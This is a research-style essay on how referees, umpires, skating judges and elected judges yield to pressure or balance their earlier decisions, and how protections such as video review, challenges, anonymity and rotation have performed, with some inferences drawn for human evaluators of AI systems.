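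Referees even up penalties most when the stakes are highest. Lopez and Snyder (2013), in *Biased Impartiality Among National Hockey League Referees*, compared penalties across the three periods of a game. In playoff games, the team with more penalties in the first period received fewer than its opponent in the second period 46% of the time and more only 26% of the time, although a rougher team should receive more in every period. In the seventh and deciding game of a playoff series, the figures were 58% and 5%. Playoff overtime ends with the first goal, so a single power play can decide a season. In 19 of the 25 overtimes with at least two penalties, the second power play went to the team that had received the first penalty.

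More recent seasons look similar. HockeyViz's *The Magnus Prediction Model, version 6* finds that referees' tendency to call the next penalty on the other team stayed roughly constant over fourteen years. After several disputed playoff games, Yost (2019) complained in *‘Game management’ at the root of NHL’s officiating issues* that officials cared more about balancing calls than about getting them right.

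### Why the calls even out

Players' behavior alone could produce this pattern. A team that has just conceded a penalty may defend more carefully, and in football a player with a yellow card has good reason to avoid a second. Players may also exploit a referee's sense of debt. Morabito and Scoppa report that Schwarz, who studied German penalties, suggested that a team that feels wronged will exaggerate falls to win the next penalty.

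Hockey offers a better test because, with rare exceptions, its penalties are not more severe for repeat offenders. Beaudoin and colleagues used each team's share of shots as a sign of how the game was going. Leading teams allowed their opponents a larger share, so the way teams play may explain why leading teams receive more penalties. But the share of shots had no clear relationship with the difference in penalties. The effect of that difference was also about as strong in the first 30 minutes, before teams have much reason to change tactics. These results and the video experiment make it unlikely that players cause most of the evening up.

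Another possibility is that the first penalty changes the referee's threshold, the amount of evidence he requires. Having given a penalty for a slight push, he may feel bound to punish every slight push, or he may regret it and demand more evidence next time. Either way, both teams' chances of a penalty would rise or fall together. Morabito and Scoppa found that they moved in opposite directions. The home team's chance fell by 6.4 points after its own penalty and rose by 3.8 after the visitors'. If the effects simply add, this corresponds to a fall of 1.3 points after either team's penalty and a balancing effect of 5.1. The away team's figures give the same fall and a balancing effect of about 3.6. A moving threshold could therefore explain a small part of the pattern.

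It might explain the Juventus referee better than it explains the averages. If the two fouls were alike, refusing both penalties was consistent and compensated nobody. He balanced the match only if the Bologna incident deserved a penalty and the earlier one did not.

The remaining explanation is that referees want to be fair to both teams, or to look fair. Morabito and Scoppa model this with a referee who suffers a cost *φ* for each mistake and a cost *θ* for leaving one team ahead by a penalty. A two-penalty imbalance costs *θ* × 2^*γ*, where *γ* is greater than 1, so a second penalty to the same team more than doubles the discomfort. The referee awards a penalty when the probability that it is deserved exceeds

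- (*φ* + *θ*) / 2*φ* for the first penalty of the match,
- (*φ* − *θ*) / 2*φ* for the opponent's reply,
- (*φ* + *θ*(2^*γ* − 1)) / 2*φ* for a second penalty to the same team.

With *φ* = 1, *θ* = 0.2 and *γ* = 2, this referee wants to be 60% sure before giving the first penalty. After that, he wants to be 80% sure before giving the same team another, but only 40% sure before giving one to the other team, so he will sometimes award a penalty he thinks is probably wrong.

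The model does not distinguish wanting to be fair from wanting to look fair, and the data barely help to separate them. Former NHL referee Kerry Fraser, whom Lopez and Snyder quote, attributed balancing to "human nature": a referee who realises he has made a mistake wants to put it right. The seventh-game results suggest that scrutiny adds to this. But football referees balanced penalties at least as much in empty stadiums (a combined effect of 8.3 points) as in front of spectators (5.5 points), though the difference could be chance. Younger referees balanced a little more than older ones, as one would expect if they feared for their careers, but that difference is also too uncertain to rely on.

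Some adjudicators alternate their decisions even when they have no one to compensate. Morabito and Scoppa cite research by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, who found that asylum judges were more likely to refuse an applicant after granting the previous one. The two applicants were not opponents, so refusing the second did not make things fairer between them. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar results is due to end. A referee could make the same mistake, which may explain some decisions that look like compensation.

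### Yielding and balancing

An adjudicator yields when their verdict moves toward whoever is pressing hardest at the time. They balance when their own earlier verdicts influence the new one, usually in favor of the party that did worse in them. If Lopez is right about American football, an official near a team's bench yields to that team. A hockey referee who evens up the penalties is balancing, and may do so even when the crowd is quiet. An arbitrator who splits the difference does something else, because the compromise is within a single award.

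To detect yielding, a researcher would compare similar cases in which different parties had the best access to the adjudicator. To detect balancing, the researcher would compare similar cases that followed different verdicts. Yielding helps the party with the best access or the loudest voice, while balancing helps the party that lost last time, even if its present case is weak.

Evening up calls and yielding to pressure can overlap in practice. A referee who expects an angry reaction from whichever team feels cheated may even up the calls to avoid it. In Lopez and Snyder's regular-season data, referees evened up calls more strongly in nearly full arenas.

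Applying the distinction between yielding and balancing to AI evaluators is an inference from referees. An auditor who softens a finding after a call from the developer would be yielding. One who goes easy on a company because the last two reports on it were harsh would be balancing. The inference about balancing is stronger for people who review AI outputs than for auditors, because reviewers make many quick judgements in a row, as referees do. Auditors issue few verdicts, though they deal with the same developers repeatedly.

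### Even totals and wrong calls

Suppose the visitors in a hockey game commit six fouls that deserve a penalty and the home team commits two. A referee who called all eight correctly would look biased against the visitors. If he called four on each team instead, his record would be even, but he would have ignored two real fouls by the visitors and punished the home team for two that did not happen.

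Subtracting one team's errors from the other's, as Pelechrinis did in basketball, does not solve this, because a difference of zero could mean no errors or ten against each side. Totals can also hide a change in which calls are made. Pantle describes Carl Kitchens's study of what happened when the NFL moved one official from behind the defence to behind the attack. Holding calls against the attack rose significantly, while the total number of penalties stayed the same.

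Even comparing penalties with results can miss the problem. In 2025, James Cochran, a statistician at the University of Alabama, helped ESPN check whether NFL teams with more penalties lose more often. Amstat News' *Cochran Dispels NFL Conspiracy Theory* (2025) reports that they do not, and that Cochran saw no evidence of systematic bias. This is some reassurance that officials have not been handing games to favoured teams, but the comparison would not reveal sideline bias, because every team has a bench and gains from its own. Compensating calls could even help produce this result by giving an advantage back to the team that had more penalties early on.

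This advantage can be large enough to matter. In *The impact of make-up calls is probably bigger than you think*, Lopez looked at NHL games that were tied after the first period. In evenly matched games, the home team's chance of winning was 7 or 8 percentage points higher if it had received two more penalties than its opponent in that period than if it had received two fewer. The data are observational, and Lopez allows that something else could explain the link. If the cause is referees evening up the penalties, they are affecting who wins even when they try not to.

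An AI auditor who has criticised two rival developers equally often may have been right every time, or may have looked harder for a fault in one to match a fault in the other. To find out which, someone would have to check each finding against the evidence.

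## Which protections have worked for sports officials, and which have backfired?

With cameras, sports leagues have come close to checking every verdict against the evidence, which most professions lack the resources to do. Leagues have also tried publicity, secrecy, salaries and new ways of appointing officials. A protection may reduce the number of mistakes without changing which side the remaining mistakes favour, so the two effects need to be measured separately.

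### Video review in the Bundesliga

Germany's Bundesliga introduced a video assistant referee in 2017, so referees can now use replays to correct wrong decisions about goals and penalties during the match. They do not usually consult the video about yellow cards, which are cautions for lesser offences and depend more on the referee's opinion.

Auferoth, Cohen and Neeman (2020), in *Judging Under Public Pressure*, compared matches played before video review, with it, and with it in empty stadiums after the pandemic began. They counted errors using a website where fans submit doubtful decisions and a panel of twelve votes on them. The panel records an error only if it directly affected the score, for example by allowing a goal after a handball. The card figures below count a red card as two yellows.

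| Period | Matches | Errors per match | Cards for visitors | Cards for home team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No video review | 3,662 | 0.38 | 2.13 | 1.74 |
| Video review, with spectators | 1,061 | 0.22 | 2.06 | 1.73 |
| Video review, no spectators | 163 | 0.21 | 2.09 | 2.24 |

Video review cut errors about goals and penalties by about two-fifths. But visiting teams still received more cards than home teams, and that gap hardly changed until matches were played without spectators. Video review had little chance to remove this home bias, because the errors it could correct had not favoured the home team. Before video review, referees made 0.18 errors per match against the home team and 0.20 against the visitors, a difference that could easily be chance.

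Auferoth and colleagues attribute this to referees' concern for their reputations. Even before referees could use replays, television viewers could see when a penalty was wrong, so a referee who gave one to please the crowd risked looking incompetent. A doubtful yellow card is much easier to defend. This explanation fits the data, but referees may also take more care over goals and penalties because they matter more than yellow cards, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. The empty-stadium result is also uncertain because it rests on 163 matches, and the home team's usual advantage in goals shrank too, which suggests that the players were behaving differently.

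The study also found that referees compensated for errors against the home team but not for errors against the visitors. After a referee had wrongly denied the home team a goal or a penalty, or wrongly allowed the visitors one, the visitors' excess of cards grew by about 0.22 per 45 minutes. The effect appeared in matches that were important to the home team and when the score was level when the error occurred. Auferoth and colleagues think that a referee who knows he has wronged the home team finds the crowd's anger more reasonable and so gives way to it.

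Video review did not stop this compensation. The estimates for the video period are about twice as large, but only 205 matches in that period contained an error, so the increase may be chance. A referee who has just seen proof of his mistake might also feel a stronger need to make up for it. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies finding that video review in football partly reduces home bias, but none finding that it eliminates the bias.

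### Letting a camera overrule the umpire

Tennis went further in 2006, when tournaments began to let players challenge line calls. A camera system called Hawk-Eye reconstructs where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, and shows the result on a screen in the stadium. If the result contradicts the officials' call, the call is void. Players have two or three challenges per set and keep a challenge when they are right.

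In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared officials' original calls in 109 men's matches played without challenges and 589 played with them. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge, so the researchers could measure both sets of calls against the same standard.

Review made officials more willing to call a close ball in. When a ball landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, they had wrongly called it "in" about 25% of the time before review, and review raised that rate by 8.6 percentage points. When a ball landed up to 20 millimetres inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The estimate of that fall is too imprecise to rely on by itself, but the overall shift from wrong "out" calls to wrong "in" calls is unlikely to be chance. The shift was smaller, and no longer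 statistically significant, when Almog and colleagues used only tournaments they had observed both with and without review.

The rules give officials a reason to call doubtful balls in, because a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct. When a ball is wrongly called in, the challenge normally settles the point, but a wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued. The umpire must then decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that decision too.

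Officials' later calls in the same match support this account. They were 11.5 points more likely to call close balls in after a challenge overturned an "out" call than after a challenge upheld one. They responded less to an overturned "in" call. Officials may also have been learning from their mistakes, but learning alone would not obviously explain why they responded more to overturned "out" calls.

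None of this made the officials less accurate overall. Their error rate for balls within 100 millimetres of the line was 1.1 points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance, so there is no sign that they relied on the cameras to catch their mistakes. But their error rate rose by 7.3 points on the hardest task, judging serves within 20 millimetres of the line.

Challenges corrected only a minority of the mistakes. Within 100 millimetres of the line, they fixed 34% of the wrong "in" calls and 22% of the wrong "out" calls. The raw figures, before any statistical controls, show how the effects combine:

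- Without review, officials made 13.9 mistakes per 100 close calls.
- With review, they made 12.5, and challenges then corrected 3.4 of these.
- About nine mistakes per 100 calls remained.

Whether the new mix of errors is better depends on how much harm each type does. Almog and colleagues calculate that if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times the damage of a wrong "out" call, review is less valuable than it would have been if the officials had not changed their behaviour.

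An AI evaluator could respond similarly. False passes come to light more easily than false fails, so a system that publicly corrects the errors it finds might make evaluators too strict. The similar incentive supports a moderately strong inference about the direction of the shift, but we can't estimate its size from tennis.

### Challenges and automation in baseball

In baseball, an umpire behind the batter judges each pitch that the batter does not swing at. A pitch is a strike if it passes through an imaginary rectangle called the strike zone, and a ball if it misses. Strikes help the pitcher and balls help the batter. Major League Baseball began letting players challenge these calls in the 2026 season. Each team starts a game with two challenges and, as in tennis, keeps a challenge that succeeds.

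Lee and colleagues studied 4.1 million of these calls from 2015 to August 2026. Players made 8,447 challenges in 2026 and won 53.6% of them. Umpires moved the edge of the zone they enforced closer to the edge the cameras used, by more than the trend of earlier seasons would predict. They did not apply that edge any more consistently than the earlier trend would predict.

As a result, umpires wrongly called strikes less often, but they wrongly called balls about as often as before. When the fastest common pitch passed close to the edge of the strike zone, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of pitches outside the zone, down from 41.9%. They still called balls on about 15% of those inside it. These figures exaggerate the improvement because Lee and colleagues measured every season against the zone that the league adopted in 2026, which umpires in earlier years were not trying to enforce.

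Favouritism toward famous players also declined. Umpires had tended to give batters with several All-Star selections a smaller strike zone, which helps a batter, and celebrated pitchers a larger one. These gaps narrowed in 2026, most clearly for batters. The favouritism resembles the extra stoppage time that Békés and colleagues found for successful football clubs, so its decline is encouraging evidence that correction can weaken a powerful party's influence. It is not proof, because every umpire came under the new system and the new zone at the same time.

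Umpires also kept their long-standing habit of calling the largest strike zone when the batter has three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when he has two strikes and no balls. A fourth ball sends the batter to first base and a third strike puts him out, so umpires seem reluctant to make the call that ends his turn. The zone shrank across all counts in 2026, but the ranking of counts by zone size stayed the same. After a challenge corrected a call at one edge of the zone, umpires adjusted that edge, but the adjustment was no longer detectable at the start of their next game.

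Challenges can create pressure as well as relieve it. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Michopoulos and co-authors found that umpires' thresholds can shift within a game when the pressure from challenges is uneven. An official may become reluctant to rule against the side that is better able to embarrass him. An appeal system for AI verdicts could have the same flaw if developers can contest a finding and the people harmed by a model cannot.

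South Korea's baseball league took the choice away from umpires in 2024 by having cameras make every ball-and-strike call. According to *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026), a reconstruction of the league's rule matches 98.6% of the automated calls, compared with about 91.5% of human calls in the two seasons before. The overall share of strikes barely changed, even though umpires had been calling balls on a seventh of the pitches in the top third of the zone and strikes on a third of those just below the zone.

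The automated system applies the same rule to every pitcher and batter, and crowds and managers can't sway its calls. But people still have to choose the rule. Lee and colleagues describe how the American league abandoned early versions of its strike zone that players found unfamiliar, and settled on one closer to what umpires already called. Players' preferences therefore influenced the standard before any game was played under it, which may be reasonable in a sport. If AI evaluators automate their scoring, interested parties would likewise have more reason to try to influence which tests are chosen.

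### Measuring accuracy without correcting it

Before the league allowed challenges, it used cameras only to grade its umpires. In 2003, 11 of its 30 ballparks had a camera system called QuesTec, which recorded where each pitch went so the league could later compare this with the umpire's call. Umpires travel between ballparks, so researchers could observe the same umpires with and without monitoring.

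Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011), in *Strike Three*, found that umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers who did not share their race or ethnicity, mainly where the umpires faced little scrutiny. Pitchers seem to have noticed, since those who expected bias threw more pitches that left the umpire little to decide, such as fastballs over the middle of the plate. In ballparks without monitoring, the pattern held for white, Hispanic and black pitchers, according to a summary by Southern Methodist University.

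The overall effect was small in the first version of the study, by Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2007). It covered every pitch from 2004 to 2006, including 1.13 million that umpires had to judge. Umpires called about 32% of these strikes, and the chance of a strike was 0.27 percentage points higher when the umpire and pitcher were the same race, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The case for bias therefore depends on separating the calls by how closely others were watching. The effect appeared in ballparks without cameras, at poorly attended games, and on pitches that could not end the batter's turn.

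Dividing data into groups makes chance patterns more likely, though here three separate measures of scrutiny gave results in the same direction. The ballparks with cameras may also have differed in other respects. Birnbaum (2010), in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, examined the study closely and doubted that it showed widespread bias. Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking* describes how researchers later revisited the question with records from 1997 to 2008 and from 1989 to 2010. *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* discusses how the answer can change with the data, the period, the statistical model and the way researchers classify players by race. Monitoring may well have reduced bias, but the finding is not settled.

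### Publicity

Justin Wolfers and Joseph Price found that NBA referees called relatively more fouls on players of a different race from their own, and the finding became national news in May 2007. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), Devin Pope, Price and Wolfers tested the effect of this publicity by comparing the seasons before and after it. The bias had continued beyond the years in the original data, but it disappeared after the press coverage.

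The timing is persuasive because the bias had lasted for years and faded only after it was publicized. Still, the evidence comes from one episode in one league, with no comparison group of similar referees who missed the news. It is also hard to tell whether referees changed because they wanted to correct themselves or because they knew statisticians were watching.

The baseball and basketball studies concern group bias, not lobbying. Nobody was asking an umpire to favour pitchers of his own race, and he lost nothing by stopping, whereas a referee who stops favouring a home club may have to face an angry manager and 30,000 spectators. Publicity and monitoring may therefore work less well against pressure from an interested party than against a prejudice the official would rather not have. The two studies support the claim that scrutiny can change expert judgement, but they are weak evidence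 that it protects an AI evaluator from pressure from a developer or a campaign group.

Observers seem to help when they want an accurate call and do harm when they want one that favors their side. Parsons and colleagues treat a large crowd as scrutiny, and they found less racial bias when more people were watching. In football, a large partisan crowd is usually a reason to expect more home bias.

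A very large audience doesn't guarantee consistent officiating either. In a 2025 discussion paper from the IZA research institute, Butler and colleagues found unexplained stoppage time at two of men's football's most-watched tournaments. Billions of viewers can see the clock, but few add up the interruptions, so this kind of leniency is hard to catch. The study had no comparable matches with small audiences, so it provides only limited evidence about the effect of scrutiny.

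### Hiding the judges' names

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five judges allegedly agreed to place a Russian figure skating pair first in exchange for the Russian judge's support for their own countries' skaters in other events, according to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*. In response, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which score.

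The argument for keeping each judge's marks secret is the same as for a secret ballot. A person who buys a vote wants proof that it was cast as agreed. If nobody can tell how a judge voted, the judge can take the bribe, or promise to obey a threatening official, and then score honestly. Secrecy should also protect judges from outsiders who would punish an unpopular mark.

Anonymity prevents journalists, skaters and statisticians from seeing whether a judge favours a particular country. Judges who make a deal may need less information than the public does, because they know what they agreed, can compare it with the final ranking, and will meet again at the next competition. If most of the judges in a bloc keep their promises, each can infer a lot from the result, so the deal can survive largely intact while the public loses the evidence of it.

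*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2014) compared skating judging before and after it became anonymous. Favouritism toward judges' own countries and vote trading together were about 20% larger afterwards, though according to Science News the increase was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that anonymity did not bring the large reduction its supporters hoped for, but weak evidence that it made matters worse. The skating union also changed the scoring system and, at least for a time, enlarged the panels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of anonymity.

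Some of the other changes had no plausible benefit. In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, Zitzewitz (2014) writes that the union began discarding three of the twelve judges' scores at random. This does not remove bias, since an average of nine randomly chosen scores is the average of all twelve plus some noise. In one case the random selection changed who won a medal. The union also altered the online score sheets of competitions held before the reform, which made those competitions harder to study.

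Secrecy suits judges who face threats from strangers, provided someone trustworthy can still examine the scores, but it is a poor remedy when the pressure comes from their own colleagues or employers, as it did in skating. An AI auditing organisation could publish its reasoning without naming the staff who wrote it, but nobody has tested whether this reduces pressure.

### Who appoints the judges

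Skating's deeper problem may have been how it chose its judges. National federations appointed them, and Zitzewitz found that the federations selected the most biased judges. In ski jumping, the international federation chose the judges for major events, and it selected the least biased ones.

Ski jumping and skating judges had opposite career incentives. Ski jumping judges favoured their compatriots less at minor competitions than at major ones, apparently to avoid spoiling their chance of an Olympic appointment. Skating judges were more biased at minor competitions than at major ones. Zitzewitz suggests that pressure from their federations may have made skating judges more biased than they wanted to be.

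The other judges on the panel also reacted differently in the two sports. In ski jumping, judges gave higher scores to athletes of their own nationality, but the other four judges marked those athletes down slightly, and the advantage disappeared. In skating, the other judges raised their marks too, and this accounted for most of the benefit of having a compatriot on the panel. Skaters even gained when their compatriots were judging other events, which is consistent with federations trading votes.

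The contrast between ski jumping and figure skating is only suggestive evidence for central appointment, because the sports also differ in how much of a performance can be measured and in their histories and customs. A stronger test would follow one sport before and after it changed who chose its judges.

### Salaries and professional status

A secure salary could protect a referee by giving him a job he wants to keep, and by paying for training and regular assessment. England's Premier League moved its leading referees to professional contracts in 2001. In *Favouritism and Financial Incentives* (2008), Neil Rickman and Robert Witt applied the stoppage-time test to matches from before and after the change. After allowing for interruptions, they found home bias only in the earlier matches.

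The comparison is useful because the rules and crowds stayed much the same. But all the referees became professional at the same time, so anything else that changed English refereeing around then could also explain the result. Professional status also combines pay with supervision, and the study cannot show which mattered.

Evidence from other leagues suggests that good pay alone does not prevent home bias. Auferoth and colleagues report that referees in Germany's top division earned a base salary of €70,000 plus €3,800 per match, when the average German wage was a little over €48,000. An official observer at each match graded the referee on, among other things, the courage to make unpopular decisions. Referees lost their jobs if the association found them biased. Visiting teams still received more cards than home teams when there was a crowd. Békés and colleagues also found home bias in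 stoppage time in a set of matches that included English ones from well after 2001.

The table below sets out the evidence for each protection in sport. Its ratings do not measure how well a protection would work for AI evaluators.

| Protection | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Video review in football | Fewer errors on goals and penalties; home bias in cards remained | Fairly strong on errors, moderate on bias |
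| Player challenges in tennis | More wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls; no loss of overall accuracy | Moderate |
| Player challenges in baseball | Calls moved toward the official zone; favouritism toward stars narrowed | Weak to moderate, because the zone changed too |
| Fully automated calls | One rule for every player | Strong on consistency; no test of pressure on those who set the rule |
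| Monitoring accuracy | Racial bias mainly where scrutiny was low | Disputed |
| Publicity | Racial bias among NBA referees disappeared | Moderate for group bias, weak for lobbying |
| Anonymity | No fall in national favouritism, and possibly a rise | Moderate that it failed, weak that it did harm |
| Central appointment | Less biased judges in ski jumping than in skating | Suggestive |
| Professional contracts | Stoppage-time bias disappeared in England; card bias persisted in Germany | Weak to moderate |

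## How do judges respond to voters, the press and hopes of promotion, and does tenure protect them?

Judges usually have more job security than referees and much more time to think. But in most American states, judges must win elections to keep their seats. Researchers can use the dates of those elections to test whether job security and time to think are enough to protect judges' decisions from outside pressure.

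The main research design compares judges with themselves. A judge who is years away from re-election has the same training, temperament and politics as she will have a month before it. If she gives longer sentences for similar crimes as the vote approaches, the vote is probably the reason. The usual regression has this form:

sentence = *β* × (nearness to re-election) + crime and defendant controls + judge effect + year effect + error.

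Nearness rises from 0 just after one election to 1 at the next, so *β* is the change in the sentence over a judge's whole term.

### Pennsylvania and Washington

In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) applied this design to 22,095 Pennsylvania sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. Sitting judges face a retention vote every ten years, a yes-or-no ballot with no opponent. Judges about to face the vote gave sentences about three to four months longer, depending on the controls, than judges who had just been retained, and the median sentence was about 12 months. Huber and Gordon attribute between 1,818 and 2,705 years of extra prison time to the approach of elections.

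The size of the effect is surprising because trial judges rarely lose their seats and voters know almost nothing about them. Huber and Gordon argue that a single notorious case can decide the vote, and that such cases nearly always involve leniency. If a judge releases someone who offends again, the police, victims' groups and reporters have strong reasons to publicise the case. Nearly every prisoner complains of a harsh sentence, so voters learn little from such complaints. A judge who wants to be safe therefore leans toward harsher sentences.

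If this is right, even harsh judges should have no reason to soften as the vote approaches. Huber and Gordon predicted each judge's harshness from age, sex and experience as a prosecutor, and estimated that even the harshest added about two and a half months to sentences before elections. Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also used Pennsylvania sentencing data, but measured harshness by the sentences a judge had already given. They found that strict judges became milder before elections while lenient ones became stricter.

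The two results are hard to reconcile. Age, sex and career are crude guides to how harsh a judge is. Past sentences are a more direct measure, but a judge whose early sentences happened to be unusually long will tend to look milder later by chance alone, so any test that uses past sentences has to rule this out. If Cohen and colleagues are right, judges decide against their own record before an election, much as referees even up penalties. But the judges would be doing so to repair their reputation with voters, not to compensate the defendant.

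Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, studied Washington State, where judges run every four years without party labels. Their main sample contains 18,447 cases of murder, rape, robbery and assault between 1995 and 2006. Sentences rose by 6.8 months, about 10% of the average, over a judge's electoral cycle. Only 39 of the 456 judges who filed for re-election had an opponent in the primary, so the threat of losing an election was mostly hypothetical.

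All Washington's judges run in presidential election years, along with the governor and the attorney general, so something other than the judges' own elections might have lengthened sentences in those years. Berdejó and Yuchtman therefore looked at judges whom nobody challenged. These judges' campaigns ended in late July, at the deadline for opponents to enter, while the other campaigns continued until November. The sentences they imposed became shorter at the end of July. Berdejó and Yuchtman also found no cycle for less serious crimes, and sentences in neighbouring Oregon, where judges run on a different timetable, did not follow Washington's pattern.

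Most of the increase came from exceptional sentences, which are those above the range recommended by the state's guidelines. These became three percentage points more likely over the cycle, and about 6% of all sentences in the sample were exceptional. When Berdejó and Yuchtman recalculated the results as if no sentence could leave the recommended range, the increase nearly disappeared. As with stoppage time in football, the shift was largest where the rules allowed the most discretion. Tighter guidelines might therefore protect against electoral pressure, though a judge who could not exceed the range might instead give sentences closer to the top of it.

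### Judges who work away from their voters

An approaching election changes a judge's incentives, but it may also put her under stress and change how the police work and which cases reach court. Researchers can separate these effects in North Carolina because its superior court judges must move to a different district every six months. The state adopted this rule in 1868 to prevent local communities from capturing their judges.

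*Electoral Sentencing Cycles* (Abrams, Galbiati and colleagues, 2019) uses felony cases from 1998 to 2010 to compare sentences that judges gave in their home districts, where they would face the voters, with sentences the same judges gave elsewhere. In the year or so before a contested election, home sentences were up to about 30 days (roughly 10%) longer. Sentences elsewhere did not rise significantly, even in districts holding their own judicial elections. Stress about losing the job does not explain the difference, because a judge would feel it in both places.

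The increase also depended on having an opponent. Incumbent judges in North Carolina had reason to fear one, since they won only 44% of contested races. Abrams and colleagues found that the longest sentences grew most, which fits the idea that judges were thinking of cases the public might hear about. Sentences did not rise for women or juveniles.

Rotation is thus one of the few protections for judges with a measured effect. It works by moving a judge away from the people who can punish her, so the shift in her decisions remains whenever she returns home. The closest equivalent for AI evaluators would be to move staff regularly between developers. The evidence from judges supports this only weakly, because a developer that dislikes a verdict can still complain to the evaluator's employer after the evaluator has moved to another developer.

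### How general is the pattern?

Most of the early evidence came from studies of single states. Dippel and Poyker (2021), in *Rules Versus Norms*, collected data from ten states and ran the same regression on serious crimes in each. The table gives their estimates of how much longer sentences become over a judge's full term. The 95% intervals are calculated from one of the two kinds of standard error they report.

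| State | How sitting judges keep their seats | Change in months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Non-partisan election | +4.3 | −6.5 to +15.1 |
| Georgia | Non-partisan election | +1.0 | −6.3 to +8.4 |
| Kentucky | Non-partisan election | +0.3 | −18.0 to +18.7 |
| Minnesota | Non-partisan election | +2.6 | −2.2 to +7.4 |
| North Carolina | Non-partisan election | +3.0 | +0.6 to +5.4 |
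| Alabama | Partisan election | +4.4 | −13.4 to +22.2 |
| Tennessee | Partisan election | +3.8 | −10.9 to +18.5 |
| Pennsylvania | Retention vote | +15.2 | +5.1 to +25.3 |
| Colorado | Retention vote | −0.5 | −22.2 to +21.2 |
| Virginia | Reappointment by the legislature | −7.7 | −22.2 to +6.7 |

Dippel and Poyker conclude that cycles exist in Washington, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, the three states in their data that others had already studied, but that the evidence elsewhere is mixed at best. They suggest the difference depends on whether incumbents usually face a challenger, which they found a much better predictor than the formal rules. This agrees with the North Carolina finding.

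The contrast between states is less sharp than it first appears. Only North Carolina's estimate is statistically significant with both kinds of standard error. Washington's is significant with only one kind, and Pennsylvania's only with the other. None of the other states' estimates differs significantly from Washington's. In *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, an earlier version of the paper, Dippel and Poyker described the evidence from Georgia, Minnesota and Kentucky as precise enough to show that those states had no cycle. But the intervals in the table for all three states include a rise as large as Washington's, so they do not rule out a cycle that large. It is safer to say that researchers have shown electoral cycles convincingly in a few states and do not know how common they are.

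### Newspapers

Judges who fear a notorious case would presumably be more cautious where reporters are watching. But newspapers may send more reporters to places with more crime or tougher judges, so simply comparing well-covered and poorly covered courts could be misleading.

Lim, Snyder and Strömberg (2015), in *The Judge, the Politician, and the Press*, relied instead on the map of newspaper circulation. Editors write more about a court when more of their readers live in its district. For each judicial district, Lim and colleagues calculated

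congruence = sum over newspapers of (the paper's share of sales in the district) × (share of the paper's readers who live there).

Congruence is each paper's share of sales in a district multiplied by the share of its readers who live there, added up across papers. If one paper has 75% of sales in the district and 80% of its readers there, and another has 25% of sales and 20% of its readers there, congruence is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The American Economic Association's *How do politicians respond to media scrutiny?* (2015) compares two Florida cities. The court district around Jacksonville contains 76% of the readers of the city's main paper, while Orlando's main paper sells most of its copies outside the Orlando district. Judges in Jacksonville therefore get more attention for reasons that have little to do with how they sentence.

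Lim and colleagues combined this measure with about 1.5 million criminal sentences from 1986 to 2006. They found that more coverage led to significantly longer sentences for violent crime from judges who ran in non-partisan elections, but had no significant effect on appointed judges or judges who ran with a party label. A party label gives voters another basis for choosing, so news stories influence them less.

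The measured effect of press coverage depends on the analysis. In a 2010 draft, *Measuring Media Influence on U.S. State Courts*, the same three economists found that coverage did not lengthen sentences in general. It roughly doubled the influence of local voters' preferences, but only where judges were elected. In both versions, the press had no measurable effect on appointed judges, which is the more useful result for designing protections.

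News can also affect a court when nobody is pressuring it. Ouss and Philippe, in *No Hatred or Malice, Fear or Affection*, found that French sentences were three months longer when the verdict followed television coverage of unrelated crimes. The effect faded quickly, and professional experience seemed to reduce it. Job security would not help, because the people passing sentence have nothing to fear from the broadcast. An evaluator might likewise judge a model more harshly in the week of a widely reported AI accident, though the finding about experience suggests that specialists would be less affected.

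### Hopes of promotion

Judges on the US federal courts of appeals hold their posts for life, so neither voters nor the president can remove them for an unpopular ruling. But some hope to join the Supreme Court, and the president chooses the nominees.

Black and Owens (2016), in *Courting the President*, identified contenders for the Supreme Court from presidents' shortlists of possible nominees. They compared how these judges voted while a seat on the Court was vacant with how they voted at other times. In a summary of the work, they give the following predicted probabilities.

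| Contender's behaviour | No vacancy | Vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in line with the president's ideology | 42% | 51% |
| Votes for the US government when it is a party | 27% | 54% |
| Writes a dissent | 8% | 18% |

Appeals judges who were never shortlisted showed none of these changes, so the cases probably were not different during vacancies. But presidents do not choose their shortlists at random, and vacancies are rare enough that a few unusual periods could affect the figures.

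The rise in dissents may reflect ambition. A dissent lets a judge state her views without compromising with colleagues, so the president can see exactly where she stands. Ambition can make an adjudicator more outspoken or more cautious, depending on who decides promotions.

A ban on promotion would remove this incentive. In *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, Epstein, Landes and Posner mention the argument that a norm against promotion would encourage independence and the counter-argument that it would give judges less reason to excel, but they don't take a side.

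AI evaluators often move between evaluation groups, developers, governments and campaign organisations. The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic is one example. The federal judges' behaviour is moderately strong evidence that a secure post does not stop people from trying to please a future employer. Evaluators could favour either side, since they may hope to work for a developer or for one of its critics.

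### What tenure and selection change

Tenure can affect verdicts by changing the incentives of sitting judges and by changing who seeks and gets the job. A comparison between elected and appointed judges mixes these two effects, because the two systems may attract different people.

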